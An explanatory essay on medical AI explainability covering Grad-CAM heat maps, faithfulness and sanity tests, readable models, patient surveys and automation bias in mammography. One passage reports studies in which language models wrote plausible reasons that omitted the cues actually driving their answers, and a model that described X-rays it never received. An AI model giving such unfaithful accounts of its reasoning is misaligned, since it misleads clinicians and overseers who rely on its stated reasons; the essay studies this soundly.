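A radiologist who knew that the model performed poorly in patients with implants would know to disregard its output for them. A heat map might help if it highlighted the implant, but it could equally highlight the organ while the implant distorted the score. But the developer has to think of implants before it can report results for them. A clinician who notices odd explanations in several patients with implants could alert the developer, and Cinà and colleagues see this kind of reporting as one reason to show explanations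 to users.

### Averages and the individual patient

A model's good average accuracy does not show whether it is right about a particular patient, but that alone is not a reason for the clinician to overrule it. Suppose a diagnosis has two possible answers, the model is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, on average. The model will be right in 18 of those cases (0.9 × 0.2 × 100) and the doctor in 8 (0.1 × 0.8 × 100).

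A doctor who always followed the model would diagnose 90 patients correctly, and one who always ignored it would diagnose 80 correctly. A doctor who knew when to overrule the model would get 98 right. The two disagree about 8 patients whom only the doctor diagnoses correctly and 18 whom only the model does. An explanation is therefore useful in these cases if it leads the doctor to overrule the model for more of the 8 than of the 18. A doctor who can't tell the two groups apart does best by following the model, however unsatisfying that is for a particular patient.

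Doctors sometimes have a specific reason to think that a particular prediction is wrong. They may know that the patient has an implant, or that a blood test contradicts the result. Cinà and colleagues describe a clinician who distrusts a prediction because the explanation treats a worrying laboratory result as harmless. That is also a specific reason, whereas a general feeling that the explanation looks odd is much weaker evidence.

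*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but does not extend that conclusion to all unexplained medical AI. This distinction makes sense because, as in the example above, a doctor with other information can catch some of the model's errors without seeing its reasons.

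### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A lithium tablet has the same contents in every hospital, whereas a diagnostic model's input depends on the scanner and its settings. Developers also release new versions of a model, and trial results for one version may not hold for the next. A psychiatrist can see whether a patient's mood improves on lithium and can measure the drug in the blood, but a radiologist who accepts a model's wrong "normal" result may not learn of the error until a year later, if at all.

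All of this calls for more testing, which many models may not get. We Count's *What's Wrong with "Explainable A.I."*, a short summary of a *Fortune* article, reports that deep learning algorithms in health care rarely undergo testing as rigorous as that required for drug approval. The summary gives no figures, and some products have been through large trials, including MASAI in breast screening. But London's argument supports reliance only on models that have passed rigorous tests, so a hospital cannot cite the history of lithium to defend a model that its vendor has tested only on stored images.

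Cinà and colleagues reject the drug comparison on other grounds. They point out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users need to know something about how the machines work to control the ways they can fail. This is a good argument for training clinicians in a model's known weaknesses. But as with laboratory tests, it supports global explanations more than local ones.

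They also note that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date. Explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins. They call the choice between testing and explanation a false one, because a hospital can demand both. But Ghassemi and her co-authors think showing an explanation can do harm by making clinicians too confident in wrong advice, and only experiments with clinicians can show who is right.

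### When people have to choose

Surveys that ask the public to weigh accuracy against explanation have produced conflicting results. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two 18-member citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Over five days, the jurors heard expert witnesses and compared three systems. One gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, one was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and one was more accurate than the expert but gave almost no explanation.

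Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing stroke and 33 chose it for matching kidneys to patients, but only 9 chose it for recruitment and 8 for criminal justice. They valued explanations more in those last two settings because they thought an explanation could help people improve their prospects. In medicine, they thought a correct result mattered more to the patient than an explanation.

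Hospital patients answered differently in Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. Of the 12,563 patients in 43 countries who answered, 70% preferred a highly accurate AI with a comprehensible decision path to a more accurate AI without one. The question gave no accuracy figures, so patients could easily have assumed the difference was trivial.

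For *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug, Sundby and colleagues asked 1,027 adults in Denmark to choose repeatedly between systems that differed in six respects. A physician's responsibility for the final decision carried the most weight in their choices, at 46.8%, compared with 27.3% for explanation and 6.6% for performance. But every system performed at least as well as a physician, and the researchers acknowledge that including a worse one would probably have given performance more weight.

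Perhaps people insist that a system be as accurate as a doctor, but beyond that prefer explanations to more accuracy. The jury votes don't fit this idea, because only 5 jurors in the stroke case and 2 in the kidney case chose the system with expert-level accuracy and partial explanations. The jurors had days to consider what the extra accuracy meant for patients, which may explain the difference, but 36 people are too few to settle the question.

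Other surveys are similarly divided. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People valued explanations most when the stakes were high, but high stakes also led them to put accuracy first when they could not have both. The 2026 review *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a study by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which skin patients gave explainability slightly more weight than accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%).

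*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) compares performance with other safeguards, though it did not ask about explanations. Its 3,000 US respondents chose between imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. They were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI outperformed a specialist than if it did worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence raised the likelihood by 18.4 points and FDA approval by 11.1.

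These preferences matter for consent and for what hospitals tell patients, but they are not evidence that explanations improve diagnosis. Respondents who ask for an understandable decision path presumably expect a true account of how the model reached its output, which a post hoc explanation may not provide.

Clinicians may care less about explanations than patients do. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a 2025 interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision if high accuracy was guaranteed. A few thought explanations would increase their trust or reveal an algorithm's weaknesses. Another said, "I actually want to know less", describing a job already overloaded with information.

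## The case for models that can be read directly

Advocates of explanations and advocates of testing have mostly argued about models that nobody can follow. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such models are rarely necessary. She wants developers to build readable models, whose steps serve as the explanation, instead of adding explanations to opaque ones.

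### Why an added explanation falls short

An explanation that reproduced everything the original model computes would be the original model, and nobody would need the opaque version. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of patients, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a clinician cannot tell which patients those are.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only facts that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Similarly, if one hospital's patients are sicker, an explanation that cites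 cloudy lungs could closely match the outputs of a chest X-ray model that recognises the hospital instead.

The argument shows only that an explanation must leave something out, and what remains can still be true. If a developer covers a breast lump in an image with a grey square and the suspicion score falls from 64 to 20, the lump affected the score, even though most of the calculation is still undescribed. It takes experiments to find out whether a given kind of explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

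Rudin also has practical objections to opaque models. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh it separately, and some may not know that. With a readable score, they could see which facts it already includes. The physician in DeGrave's example needed the same information to avoid counting old age twice. COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 5% for a score with five inputs.

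### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method behind many of the heat maps in medical imaging. The method was designed for convolutional neural networks, which use layers of small filters to detect patterns in an image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern appears. The rest of the network turns the feature maps into a score for each diagnosis.

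Grad-CAM starts with the gradient for each cell in a feature map, which is the rate at which the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.

1. Average the gradients within each feature map to get one weight for that map: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j). Here y is the score, Aₖ(i,j) is the value of map k in cell (i,j), and Z is the number of cells.
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell: S(i,j) = Σ αₖAₖ(i,j), summed over all the maps.
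3. Replace negative totals with zero, so that the heat map shows only evidence in favour of the diagnosis.

Software then stretches the grid over the image. In two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm across, larger than many lung nodules.

Suppose a network has two feature maps, each with 2 × 2 cells.

| Cell | Map 1 value | Map 1 gradient | Map 2 value | Map 2 gradient | Weighted sum | Heat map |
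|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The gradients of map 1 average 0.5 and those of map 2 average −0.2. The weighted sum for the top left cell is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, making it the brightest cell on the heat map. But map 1's gradient in that cell is 0 and map 2's is slightly negative, so a small increase in either value there would not raise the score. The cell is bright because the weights are averages that include gradients from elsewhere in the grid.

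HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each value by the gradient in its own cell. With these numbers, its brightest cell would be the bottom right, at 1.4, and the top left would be blank. Averaging the gradients does no harm in networks that simply average each feature map and add up the results with fixed weights, because every cell in a map then has the same gradient. Even in those networks, the last step discards information, so the top right cell, which counts against the diagnosis, looks the same on the heat map as a cell with no effect.

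### Do heat maps depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys the learning, so a heat map that reflects it should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

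Grad-CAM maps and plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which draws fine outlines, gave almost the same maps after the researchers randomised the weights, and so did a method combining it with Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. With two other methods, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several layers. Someone judging those maps by eye could easily have accepted them as explanations.

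Passing this test shows only that a heat map depends on the model. Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation passed versions of the test in which an image contains several objects but only one determines the label.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the randomisation test on eight saliency methods, using two public sets of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 images for pneumothorax and one of 14,863 for pneumonia. Five of the eight methods failed on the pneumothorax images and two failed on the pneumonia images. Grad-CAM passed on both, and so did Guided Backpropagation, contrary to the earlier result. They counted a pass when the randomised network's map differed from the original as much as maps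 of two unrelated X-rays differ from each other, so the choice of threshold may explain part of the disagreement.

They also compared the highlighted areas with areas experts had marked. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 for a map that highlights all the disease and nothing else. For pneumothorax, the best heat-map method scored 0.224, while a network trained to outline the disease scored 0.404. As a baseline, the researchers averaged the marked areas from earlier patients and used that average as the map for every patient. This baseline scored 0.142, and only one of the eight methods did significantly better. The method with the best location scores, XRAI, failed the randomisation test on both sets.

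When the researchers trained the same kind of network twice, the two networks' heat maps of the same image often looked quite different. All eight methods failed at least one test.

### The right place for the wrong reason

A heat map can miss the disease and still be faithful, meaning that it shows what the network used. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, imagine a dataset in which every X-ray with a fracture carries the marker "R" and every other X-ray carries "L". A network trained on it uses only the marker. A heat map that highlights the marker is faithful but never finds a fracture, while one that highlights bones at random will sometimes hit a fracture and so get a better location score. Similarly, two networks with different weights may use different cues, so their heat maps can differ and both be faithful.

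CheXlocalize is a public set of chest X-rays on which radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. In tests by Wienholt and colleagues, the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 37.6% of the time on average, compared with 81.4% for a point chosen by a radiologist. For enlarged hearts, the figures were 37.6% and 97.2%. But radiologists outline the whole heart, and a network may need only its edges, so some of the maps' misses could accurately show what the network used.

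A heat map that locates a lesion poorly is still a problem for a clinician who wants to know where to look. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 heat maps that one kind of network produced for three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

A deletion test measures faithfulness more directly. Researchers remove parts of the image, starting with those the heat map marks as most important, and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven heat-map methods this way on a network that classified breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed 5% of the image at a time and averaged the model's confidence across all the steps, so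 a lower average means a more faithful map.

Deleting parts in random order scored 0.512, while Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both scored 0.336, where lower is better. Grad-CAM maps therefore contained information about what this network used. The other methods scored between about 0.40 and 0.45, including HiResCAM at 0.417, although its arithmetic looks more careful than Grad-CAM's. For one malignant case, nearly all the heat maps highlighted the lesion, including those from methods that did poorly in the deletion test, so a radiologist could not have picked out the better methods by eye.

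The result depends on how researchers remove parts of the image. The figures above come from blocking the chosen parts inside the network. When Poolpol and colleagues painted them black instead, random order and Grad-CAM scored nearly the same, at 0.355 and 0.347. A scan full of black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence probably falls whichever squares are black. The network was also right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate networks.

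Other recent results for Grad-CAM and related methods are mixed. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) reports that these methods did significantly better than other fast methods on a similar test with prostate tissue. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (2025) found that when networks confidently classified cancers as normal, the Grad-CAM maps showed no relevant activation. Such a map may well be faithful, since the network perhaps detected nothing suspicious, but it doesn't help a radiologist catch these errors, which are the most dangerous.

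Developers can at least check a heat map before showing it to clinicians. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends stating which layer of the network a Grad-CAM map comes from, then running randomisation and deletion tests and comparing the map with experts' markings. This comparison helps judge location, but as the fracture example shows, it provides little evidence of faithfulness.

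These tests support a weaker version of Rudin's premise. Some heat maps roughly indicate which areas influenced a score, but they do not show how the model used those areas. Rudin illustrates this with heat maps of a dog photograph that look almost identical for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute."

### Written reasons can be unfaithful too

When a language model writes out its reasons, the text is another output rather than a record of the calculation, so the model may be less readable than it seems. It produces the reasons as it produces the answer, by predicting text piece by piece, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons determined the answer. Having the model write its reasons first helps somewhat, because the answer can then depend on them, but the answer can still depend on other things.

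Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic inserted hints into questions for models that reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

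Those experiments used text questions and models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages may not apply to current medical software. But the problem extends to radiology, where the text-only model in *Mirage* wrote convincing explanations of chest X-rays it had never received.

Developers can test a model's rationale by editing the image. If the rationale cites lines radiating from a mass, removing those lines from the image should lower the suspicion score, and the new rationale should no longer mention them. If the score stays the same, the lines were probably not the reason for it.

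### A score that a clinician can add up

The simplest readable models are points scores. Physicians have developed hundreds of them, usually by hand. Rudin's group created software that finds good scores automatically by minimising

average prediction error + λ × number of items in the score,

where every item is worth a whole number of points from −10 to 10. The number λ sets the price of complexity. In a version that counts the share of wrong classifications, a λ of 0.01 means that the software adds an item only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. The search is difficult because the number of possible scores is enormous. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a score by adding, removing and rounding items.

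Suppose such a score estimates the risk that a lung nodule is cancer.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Lines radiate from the edge | 2 |
| Wider than 15 mm | 1 |
| Has grown since an earlier scan | 2 |
| Contains calcium in a harmless pattern | −3 |

The risk of cancer is 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points)), which gives 5% for 0 points, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3 and 73% for 4. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

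A patient has a 20 mm nodule, and the software reports radiating lines. Together these score 3 points, which means a risk of 50%. The radiologist looks again and decides that the lines are blood vessels passing behind the nodule. Without the 2 points for the lines, the risk is 12%. If an opaque network had given the same 50%, the radiologist could not have worked out the corrected figure. The radiologist can also see from the table that the score doesn't include smoking, and can take it into account separately.

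This score is readable only after someone has identified the findings. If a neural network detects the radiating lines, that step is still opaque, although the radiologist can check its result by eye.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a 1990s project in the United States. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

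The rule reflected the benefit of the intensive care that hospitals gave these patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home instead. The team decided not to use the neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had found.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model. It calculates the log odds of death as

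b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …,

where b is a constant and each f is a separate curve that the model learns from the data. The model also includes a few terms for pairs of characteristics. A doctor can look at each curve and see how much it raises or lowers the risk at every value. The asthma term lowered it, and so did the term for a history of chest pain, probably for a similar reason. Developers can correct a term of this kind without retraining the rest of the model. Caruana and colleagues found that the additive model was about as accurate as the opaque methods they tried.

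The curves showed the pattern, but it took people who knew how hospitals treat asthma to recognise it as a problem. They found it by inspecting the whole model before anyone used it, so the case supports global explanations for developers more than local ones for a doctor with one patient. Deleting a term also doesn't always remove its effect. If the records also listed asthma inhalers, the model could have learned much of the same pattern from those.

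### Reading a model that works on images

An additive model suits hospital records because variables such as age and blood pressure are meaningful on their own. Readable models for images have to divide the image into larger units because a single pixel is not meaningful by itself.

MedicalPatchNet cuts a chest X-ray into 64 squares and uses the same neural network to score each square independently. It then averages the 64 scores and converts the average into a probability. If there were only four squares, with scores of 6, 2, −1 and −3, the average would be 1 and the probability 73%. If the first square contained only a chest tube, a radiologist could replace its 6 with 0. The average would fall to −0.5 and the probability to 38%. Unlike a Grad-CAM map, a map of these scores shows the values used to calculate the probability.

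In one published example, the model wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and its map traced the course of a chest tube. When the researchers applied Grad-CAM and two related methods to an ordinary network, the resulting maps also highlighted the tube, though less clearly. Either kind of map would have given a radiologist a chance to notice this shortcut.

Other shortcuts would remain hidden. Rudin writes that with a readable model, or even an added explanation, the fault in the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues "would never have gone unnoticed". But in that study, most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that a cue of this kind, such as a manufacturer's typical contrast, affects all the squares alike and leaves their map looking fairly even. The network that scores each square is also opaque, so a radiologist can see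 that a square counted towards pneumonia but not what in it was responsible.

### Comparing with learned examples

Rudin's group has developed networks that classify an image by comparing it with prototypes, which are parts of training images that the network has selected as typical of a class. To identify a bird, the network might compare its head, throat and feathers with those of a clay-coloured sparrow and add up the weighted similarities. The explanation consists of the same prototypes and similarities that the network uses to reach its answer.

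In 2021, Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues applied this approach to masses on mammograms. Their model compares the edge of a mass with learned examples of smooth, blurred and spiculated edges, and uses the result to estimate the chance of cancer. Unlike an ordinary heat map, it shows the radiologist how it classified the edge, so the radiologist can disagree. Radiologists had marked the relevant areas on some of the training images, and the training procedure penalised the network for relying on anything outside them. The researchers reported that the model was at least as accurate as comparable opaque networks.

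The network calculates similarity from numerical features it has learned, so it may match two masses because their images have a similar grain, while the radiologist assumes that their edges are alike. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that deliberately designed noise, or even the traces left by JPEG compression, could cause a prototype network to make comparisons that made no sense to people. Training the network on expert markings reduces this risk but cannot remove it, since a misleading texture can also lie inside the marked area.

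### Passing through named features

A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that clinicians already use and then bases its diagnosis on them. In a strict version, the diagnosis uses nothing else from the image. A radiologist can therefore check each feature, correct a wrong one and see how the diagnosis changes, much as they can with the points score.

Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, describe a model that predicts eight features of a lung nodule, including its margin, texture, calcium and radiating lines. They chose a hybrid design, in which the diagnosis also uses other information from the scan, because eight imperfectly labelled features might miss something important. They warn that the features are not "a complete causal explanation" of each decision. A radiologist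 could therefore correct all eight and find that the diagnosis barely changed.

Even a strict version can carry hidden information. Suppose the network expresses "radiating lines" as a number from 0 to 1. It could learn to give 0.71 for images from one scanner and 0.74 for images from another. The radiologist would read both as "probably present", while the next stage used the difference to tell the scanners apart. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that feature-based models encode such information, and that the obvious remedies did not fully prevent it. Restricting each feature to "yes" or "no" leaves less room for hidden information, but also discards legitimate information about borderline cases.

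### How much accuracy a readable model costs

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Borra and colleagues write that models transparent by design often lack the capacity for complex imaging data. London warns against giving up accuracy for a model that is easier to follow.

Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models are generally harder to read. Her evidence is strongest for records with meaningful entries, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and her team gained more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them. She also offers a theoretical reason. With limited data, many different models fit about equally well, and a large enough set of good models probably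 includes a simple one, though there is no guarantee that anyone can find it.

Wienholt and colleagues made an unusually direct comparison for images by training MedicalPatchNet and an ordinary network with the same components on the same 223,414 chest X-rays.

| Average over findings | MedicalPatchNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, 10 findings | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| AUC, all 14 labels | 0.902 | 0.911 |
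| Sensitivity, all 14 labels | 76.3% | 79.8% |
| Specificity, all 14 labels | 85.1% | 84.4% |

There was practically no difference on ten findings. Across all 14 labels, the readable model missed about 35 more of every 1,000 positive cases and raised about 7 fewer false alarms per 1,000 negative ones. The shortfall was clearest for pneumonia, where larger squares worked noticeably better. A model that scores each square separately cannot compare distant parts of an image, which some diagnoses require. For example, an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs together suggest congestion.

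Wienholt and colleagues also tried to train two existing prototype networks on the same X-rays, using the published code and default settings. One performed close to chance, and the other made meaningful predictions for only a few of the 14 labels. More careful tuning might have helped, but Rudin herself says these networks are harder to train than ordinary ones.

Ali and colleagues' lung-nodule model had an AUC of 0.94 on new patients from the dataset used to develop it and 0.79 on a separate dataset. Its named features did not prevent the drop in accuracy that opaque models often show at a new hospital. Both readable and opaque models therefore need the testing that London asks for.

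Rudin has proposed that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Given the chest X-ray results, the stricter rule would favour MedicalPatchNet for several findings but still allow an ordinary network for pneumonia. The weaker rule would at least give a hospital the figures to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth losing a readable calculation.

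## How far readers follow wrong advice

Any diagnostic model will sometimes be wrong, whether or not people can understand its reasoning, and every position described so far relies on clinicians to catch at least some of its errors. Since the early 2000s, researchers have measured how well clinicians catch such errors, mostly using software that gives a mark, a score or a category without a reason.

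Wrong advice can mislead a reader in two ways. The reader may believe a false alarm from the software and recall a healthy patient, or may relax when the software leaves a disease unmarked and miss it too.

### Cancers that older software left unmarked

Early computer-aided detection software for mammography marked spots for a reader to check but did not score them. One commercial product, the R2 ImageChecker, placed about two marks on an average exam, so nearly all its marks in ordinary screening were false. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without it, and their average sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly.

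The software had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond to such failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 exams, 30 with cancer (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). Of the 30 exams with cancer, the software had marked the cancer in 10, only other places in 11, and nothing in 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the exams with the software's output. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, so the team asked 19 other readers to judge the same exams without the output.

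| Exam | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

With the software, readers recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as without it. They also did better on unmarked exams of healthy patients, so the absence of marks seems to have made them less likely to recall a patient, whether or not the patient had cancer.

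Six senior readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without it. The team could not assign readers at random, because it recruited the second group only after the first result. But 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, so weaker qualifications are unlikely to explain the software group's lower figure.

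Alberdi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Readers may have searched unmarked exams less carefully and never noticed the cancer, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. In the second case, they were using the software to judge findings, although its makers had designed it only to draw attention to them.

Either habit would have been fairly sensible in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 exams included 6 to 11 unmarked healthy exams and only 1 or 2 unmarked cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked exams were cancers, and nobody had told the readers that the software would do worse. Of the ten readers who later answered a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five had found its marks more useful.

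### Skilled readers can lose more

The average result of the British trial concealed that the software improved some decisions and worsened others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial's data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it unaided, and a reader's skill as unaided sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. They estimated how the software changed the chance of a correct recall at each level of skill and difficulty.

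Among the 44 less skilled readers, sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points. Among the six most skilled readers, sensitivity for the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points from about 40%. Over the whole trial, the first group made roughly 32 more correct recalls and the second made roughly 13 fewer.

The software was least useful on the difficult cancers, where readers most needed help. It correctly marked only 4 of those 15, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. A strong reader who might have recalled a patient with a difficult cancer unaided therefore usually saw no mark on it.

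This was an exploratory analysis, and the researchers drew the boundaries between groups after seeing where the effects appeared. The estimated loss is based on about 90 readings by six people and could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 26 points. Readers who ranked highest partly by luck would also tend to do worse on another reading. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because skill and sensitivity did not correlate significantly.

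### When the suggested category is wrong

Some software goes beyond marking where to look and proposes a conclusion. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen in advance by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

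| Radiologists | Number | Average mammography experience | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the advice was right. Experience helped when the advice was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time. Suggestions that were too high swayed the inexperienced group most, with an average bias of 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 in the other groups. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, inexperienced radiologists rated the system's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10.

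The system's suggestions were right 70% of the time. At that rate, these figures imply that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 62% of the time and very experienced ones 71%. Inexperienced radiologists would have done better by accepting every suggestion, because they rejected a fifth of the correct ones and caught only a fifth of the errors. If the system had been wrong only 5% of the time and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the two groups would have been correct 77% and 80% of the time.

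The experiment had no unaided readings, so it cannot show how much of the drop the advice caused. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the other 28, radiologists would have made more errors on them anyway. Sánchez (2026), whose review *Augmentation or erosion?* covers this experiment, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or design-limited studies and does not establish how large the effects are.

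Readers in this study could also see some indication of the system's reasons. Image captions in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describe a heat map that the system displayed with its result, and that could be turned off. The heat map did not prevent the errors. To learn whether it reduced or increased them, researchers would have to show readers the same wrong advice with and without it.

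### Missed cancers and eye movements

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested Lunit, a current commercial product. They published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammography exams unaided. Six weeks later they judged them again with the software, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose exams that included an unusually large number of software errors. The software had missed the cancer in 14 exams and raised a false alarm in another 14. It had correctly marked the cancer in 26 and left 6 cancer-free exams unmarked.

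When the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. On healthy exams with a false mark, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, though many people would expect it to fall. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these exams. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding unaided, but only two did with the software, even though it displayed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. These low scores may have reassured the readers that the region was only mildly suspicious.

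All ten readers worked unaided first, so some of the change could have come from the order of the rounds. If the readers had become less inclined to recall women by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen even without the software.

Cameras recorded the readers' fixations, the moments when their eyes rested on one spot. On cancers that the software had missed, the rate fell from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second. On false alarms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort" where the software had not marked the right area.

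The change in search was small, however. At the lower rate, readers made less than one fixation fewer over the median 25 seconds they spent on an exam without marks. The missing fixation might occasionally have landed on the cancer, but the difference seems too small to explain a 32-point drop in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless, as Alberdi and colleagues had suspected with the older software.

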